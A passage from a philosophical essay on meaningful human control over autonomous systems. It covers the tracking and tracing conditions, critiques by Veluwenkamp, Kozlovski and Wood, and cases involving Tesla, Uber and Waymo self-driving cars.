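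Hijacking fits the tracing condition less neatly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this condition to a manipulated or brainwashed person, whose behaviour is "responsive to someone's reasons, but not to the agent's reasons". That describes a hacked drone well, but the hacker may understand the drone perfectly and know that others will blame her for what it does, so its actions trace back to at least one person. Read literally, the theory allows a hacked drone to be under meaningful human control, though not its owner's. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own better excludes such cases. A defender could say that a hacker is not one of the "relevant" people, but the theory would then need a rule for deciding who is.

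The remedies differ too. Under the theory, designers should change the machine, its surroundings, or the training of its users rather than rely on direct control.

### Which reasons a system should track

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. Her belief and her wish to stay dry are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, no fact counts in favour of taking the umbrella, so she has no normative reason to take it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked out the tracking condition in more detail in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, but Veluwenkamp objects that they treat intentions, plans and goals as reasons.

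He argues that a system must track normative reasons. Guidance control is attractive because it explains why, for example, an addict with irresistible desires lacks control. The addict acts on motivating reasons, but she cannot act on the facts that count against taking the drug. A theory that draws its plausibility from guidance control must therefore also be about normative reasons.

This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the verdict on the commander who knowingly breaks the laws of war. Her weapon tracks her motive of military advantage, but the facts that matter most count against the attack. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails the condition, although the commander is clearly to blame.

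Veluwenkamp finds a further problem. Some reasons are agent-relative, such as a person's reason to visit a woman because she is his own mother. Others are agent-neutral. If the reason for the visit is that it would produce happiness, then anyone who could produce as much happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. His argument is this:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
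2. Tracking plays an important role in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this role, because the designer and the operator have the same reasons.
4. The theory is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp offers three solutions. Defenders of the theory can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many versions of a popular moral outlook. They can let systems track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they can no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza for support. Or they can use tracing alone to identify who is responsible, which is the solution he prefers. This would change little in the 2018 version of the theory, because that version already uses tracing to lead back to a responsible person, and the quotations Veluwenkamp uses to support his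 second premise come from two other papers that Santoni de Sio co-wrote.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that systems should always ignore motivating reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund. It is not obvious that the car should refuse, even though the trip is a terrible idea. Veluwenkamp could answer that an adult's right to decide where to go is itself a normative reason. Someone would then have to say how much this right weighs against the child's loss.

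There may be no correct answer because, as Kozlovski argues, reasons often fail to settle a choice. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A system that tracked every relevant reason would still need some way of choosing in such cases. Tracing also becomes harder. If an AI system recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons do not favour either, the doctor can list points in that patient's favour but cannot explain why the other should go without. Designers could have the system make no recommendation then, though this might make it much less useful.

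### Whether a system must track reasons at all

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He controls the temperature of his office by setting a thermostat. Suppose a colleague coming to a meeting there has a medical condition and needs a warm room. That is a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. If Wood forgets to adjust the thermostat, he is at fault, but he still controls it. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land.

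The gun is a weak counterexample. The shooter is responsible, and tracing explains why. But people who demand meaningful human control over weapons care above all about whom the weapons hit, and the shooter has very little control over that. The thermostat is harder to dismiss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the whole arrangement, including the person who sets the temperature, has to respond to reasons. Kozlovski interprets their idea of a system this broadly. On that reading, the office heating may meet this requirement, because its owner can respond to his colleague's needs even if he forgets on one occasion.

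Wood is also closer to their view than his criticism suggests. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or deploy it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. This is the same kind of solution as a separate lane for self-driving cars. He also agrees that people can control a weapon without supervising it during the attack. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

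Wood is more worried about some systems that only recommend targets and leave the decision to a human operator. The operator may come to trust the system's judgement more than their own and simply accept what it recommends. The operator then approves every strike but, in Wood's view, does not meaningfully control any of them.

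## Why operational control is neither enough nor always required

The driver of a partly automated car can be in much the same position as Wood's operator, nominally in charge of a machine but mostly accepting what it does. Traffic psychologists already had a well-known account of what it takes to drive. In 1985 John Michon divided the task into three levels:

- **Strategic planning** is deciding where to go and by what route.
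- **Tactical manoeuvring** covers actions such as overtaking or changing lanes.
- **Operational control** is the moment-to-moment handling of the car, such as steering and braking.

Each level constrains the one below it. A plan to drive home limits which turnings make sense, and a turning determines how far to move the wheel.

Operational control resembles what Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio call direct control, but a person can have either without the other. They count watching over a task as direct control, so a driver who watches the road while software steers has direct control but not operational control. Direct control must also be conscious, so an experienced driver who works the pedals without thinking about them has operational control but not direct control. Software can also have operational control of a car, but it could have direct control only if it were conscious.

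Engineers use "operational control" in two ways. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three crashes and concludes that none of the drivers had operational control, because they were not physically doing anything to move their cars. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) defines it as the ability to interact with the car's controls. The first use refers to an activity and the second to an ability, which is the essay's contrast between controlling and control. The activity is the more useful meaning here, since almost anyone in a driver's seat has the ability.

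### A plan is not enough

In 2019, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned Michon's levels into a general account of control, on which a car is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. They object that this account might count a person as in control because the car is carrying out a very general plan of hers, through processes she neither understands nor controls. They also object that it treats human and artificial controllers alike, although only humans can be responsible for what goes wrong.

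Michon was describing a driver's tasks, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio admit it is unclear how far his levels amount to a theory of control. Their complaints are therefore about what happens when engineers use the levels as such a theory. A passenger who types in her address has made a strategic decision, and the car responds by taking her home, but this hardly shows that she controls how it behaves around cyclists on the way.

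### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio keep the idea of levels but apply it to reasons, which they order by how closely each influences what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is very close to the car's behaviour. A plan to get home safely is more distant, and a traffic law or a social value is more distant still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and work through closer ones. For example, the plan to get home takes effect through many small decisions to turn or brake.

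The scale draws on the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman distinguished intentions for the present from plans for later, and Joseph Raz argued that norms can be reasons for action too. Only the order of the reasons matters, not the delay. A rover on Mars may respond to a controller's wish to avoid a crater about 14 minutes late, but that wish is still closer to the rover's behaviour than the purpose of the mission is.

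Drivers typically hold the near reasons and plan their own journeys, while governments express more distant reasons through laws. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as an example, that a car could follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. They imagine Lucy, who insists on driving herself home in fog. Her car lets her, until it swerves around a wreck she has not seen. Her neighbour John sees the wreck but would rather not stop. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to get home.

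The rule works well for Lucy, since she would presumably thank the car. John's case is harder because his car responds to society's reasons against his own, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily campaigning for such cars. A reason's distance is also a poor guide to its importance. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, point out that a driver may be right to cross a solid line to avoid a collision. A car that always put the more distant reason first might obey the road marking and crash, unless its designers had also included the law's exceptions. People can use the scale to identify whose reasons a car is following, but they still have to decide whose it should follow.

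### The 2016 Tesla crash

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed but required him to stay alert and be ready to take over. The car's sensors did not detect the lorry, and its emergency braking system neither warned him nor braked. Tesla argued that the car had worked within its limits and that the driver had not been monitoring it properly, despite several warnings.

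If the driver had pressed the brake in time, the car would have stopped. It responded well to near reasons, so by that standard he could have controlled it throughout. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that he intended both to let the car drive and to arrive safely. Once he had stopped driving, the car did not reliably keep him safe. It did not detect the lorry, and it could not detect that he was not going to intervene. A better system might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

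Tesla's design let the driver give up the job of avoiding lorries without ensuring that anything else would do it. One might object that no car responds to its driver's wish to arrive safely, since even an old car with no automation will go straight into a lorry if nobody brakes. But the driver of an old car knows that avoiding lorries is her job, and she is already doing the driving.

Telling the driver to keep watching does not solve the problem. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues cite extensive research showing that people who only monitor a system become less aware of what is happening and react more slowly. Calvert, Johnsen and George report that drivers need between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated system. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26. The essay recommends direct control where automatic behaviour may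 conflict with a person's goals, but a driver who only watches may be unable to follow this advice for long.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always increase meaningful human control, and that better automation can increase it. This supports the essay's stronger claim that delegation can add control, but only if the machine responds better to the relevant human reasons than the arrangement it replaces.

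### Controlling a car without driving it

If a car can respond to distant reasons, people who never drive it can share in controlling it. A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of an update that makes a car more careful by lowering its top speed and keeping it further from other traffic. According to Mecacci and colleagues, an engineer who wrote the software or a policymaker who regulated its use may control the car and be partly responsible for what it does. They say such a person's influence depends largely on how well her reasons explain the car's behaviour, even if her causal connection to it is weak.

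It seems that a person does not control a system just because her reasons explain its behaviour. A retired engineer's reasons may explain why a car brakes early, but she can no longer do anything about it. The 2019 paper has a better test of control, since it requires a system's behaviour to change along with people's reasons. Lawmakers share in control of driverless cars if the cars drive differently when the law changes.

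Combining the two kinds of control gives four possibilities:

| Does a person have operational control? | Is there meaningful human control? | Driving case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A trained, alert driver in an ordinary car |
| Yes | No | A driver who has to take the wheel a second before a crash |
| No | Yes | A driverless car on roads it can handle, whose designers know its limits and accept responsibility |
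| No | No | The Tesla in 2016 |

The driver who takes over at the last second shows why operational control is not enough. In an emergency, the software can hand the car back whether or not the driver is ready. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues observe that this leaves no gap in operational control, because either the software or the driver always has it. There is still a gap, however, if the driver cannot do anything useful with that control.

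An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 came close to this. The software detected her six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car had to brake. But emergency braking was switched off, and the system was not designed to alert the operator, who was supposed to intervene but was distracted.

The driverless car in the table shows that operational control is not always required. It is also the most contentious of the four cases, because it is hard to tell whether a real car meets the description.

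### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis are a good test. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 5 November three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering work zones (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there was no collision on Highway 101 and nobody was hurt.

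In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes another incident the next day, when a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and in June it reported more than a dozen incursions to federal regulators. It resumed the rides later in the year.

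This application of the theory is an interpretation and does not come from Santoni de Sio or his colleagues. Asking about operational control reveals little, since software was driving the cars both when they behaved well and when they entered the closure. Asking about tracking reveals more, because the road authority had reasons for the closure, above all the safety of the people working there, and the cars did not respond to those reasons. One such mistake might be bad luck, but repeated mistakes after attempts to fix the problem suggest that the system did not reliably track the authority's reasons.

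It may still have tracked other reasons. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is true, the cars respond well overall to the reason not to hurt people, but this does not show that they respond to a closed lane. Under the theory, then, Waymo's cars might be under meaningful human control on city streets but not on freeways with roadworks. California's order fits this view, because it restricted where the cars could go but let them keep running on ordinary streets.

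Tracing gives a mixed result. Waymo cannot blame an inattentive driver, as Tesla did, so it is clearer who should answer for the cars. But tracing also requires that someone understand what the cars can do. Waymo knew about the problem in June and presumably thought it had dealt with it before resuming freeway rides. If so, it overestimated its cars. A Waymo spokesperson called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the department saw a recurring problem.

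Putting a person back behind the wheel is not an obvious remedy. Waymo sensibly continues to test on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat, but Uber also had an operator in its car in 2018. Before it would reopen the freeways, the department instead asked for proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which in the theory's terms is a request for better tracking.

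The department had distant control through its power to change Waymo's permit. It did so on 11 November, six days after the cars entered the closure, which was quick for a regulator but too late to protect anyone working on the road that night.

### Are the office lights under control after all?

The department's power over Waymo resembles a university department's power over its automatic lights. According to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, the university department controls the lights because its members can reverse their decision at a meeting. The 2019 criticism of Michon seems to apply to these members too, since they made a general decision and left the details to a machine.

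A defender of the essay could reply that the system includes the department as well as the lights. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves say that a system's responsiveness may come from the people in it. If a visitor has a good objection and the department changes the lights, the whole arrangement has responded to a reason. But by that standard, the whole arrangement of cars, companies and regulators also responds to reasons when a manufacturer updates its software or a regulator orders a recall after a fatal crash. Nobody would say that this gave the driver who died enough control.

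Overall control, as the essay describes it, is therefore too loose for cars, though probably not for lights. With cars, as with the essay's drones, a response that comes after the harm is too late.

The essay's test is stricter than the later theory in one respect, because it requires control by a particular group rather than by any suitable people. Suppose university administrators install the lights, understand them and take responsibility for them, and the lights respond well to the need to save energy. The lights may then be under meaningful human control according to the later theory, but the people who work in the corridor have no control over them by the essay's test, because they cannot change the decision. People subject to someone else's machine may care more about whether they control it themselves than about whether someone suitable does.

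### Control by everyone and by nobody

Engineers have been trying to make the theory usable. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, argues that competing interpretations have divided the field. He reviews work on weapons, driving and healthcare, and proposes a framework for any autonomous system. The framework places people and organisations at different distances from the machine. He criticises an earlier framework for weapons because it includes only the operator. He also describes a method that scores how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert over it.

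Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, industry and government. The participants agreed that drivers of partly automated cars often lack meaningful control, and that some don't know which mode their car is in. They proposed ongoing assessment of drivers and safety certification that covers each software update, since an update can change how a car behaves after its owner has learned to use it. The workshop is weak evidence that meaningful human control is the best concept for finding such problems, because the group was small and invited, and the session opened with a presentation on the concept's importance. But the proposals are specific enough for regulators to try.

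The participants also warned that naming someone as liable does not settle who is really responsible. This points to a difficulty with spreading control. If drivers, engineers, managers and lawmakers all have some control over a car, each may reasonably expect another to prevent an accident, and perhaps no particular person could have prevented it.

Mecacci and colleagues' example of a zebra crossing shows how small a share of control can become. They propose a traffic system that puts pedestrians' reasons first, as long as these fit with the reasons of car users, designers and road authorities. If a pedestrian loiters on the crossing to hold up traffic, priority passes to the people in the cars, who may honk or steer around her but may not hurt her. They regard everyone as in control until their reasons conflict with those of people higher in the order. This is a sensible way to run a crossing,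 but the pedestrian has less control than Mecacci and colleagues suggest, because she would lose it as soon as she disagreed with the authorities.

The theory addresses this through tracing, which requires at least one person who understands the system and her own responsibility for it. This rules out some cases of control by nobody, but it may not rule out enough. A junior engineer could understand why a car drives into roadworks and feel responsible for it, yet have no authority to take the car off the road. Mecacci and colleagues add that a controller must be able to steer the system's behaviour if its design requires this, but the engineer lacks authority because of her place in the company, not the car's design. The essay's question about who can reverse a decision is useful here. At least one person who understands a freeway taxi's limits should also have the authority to stop it and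 be able to do so before it reaches the cones.
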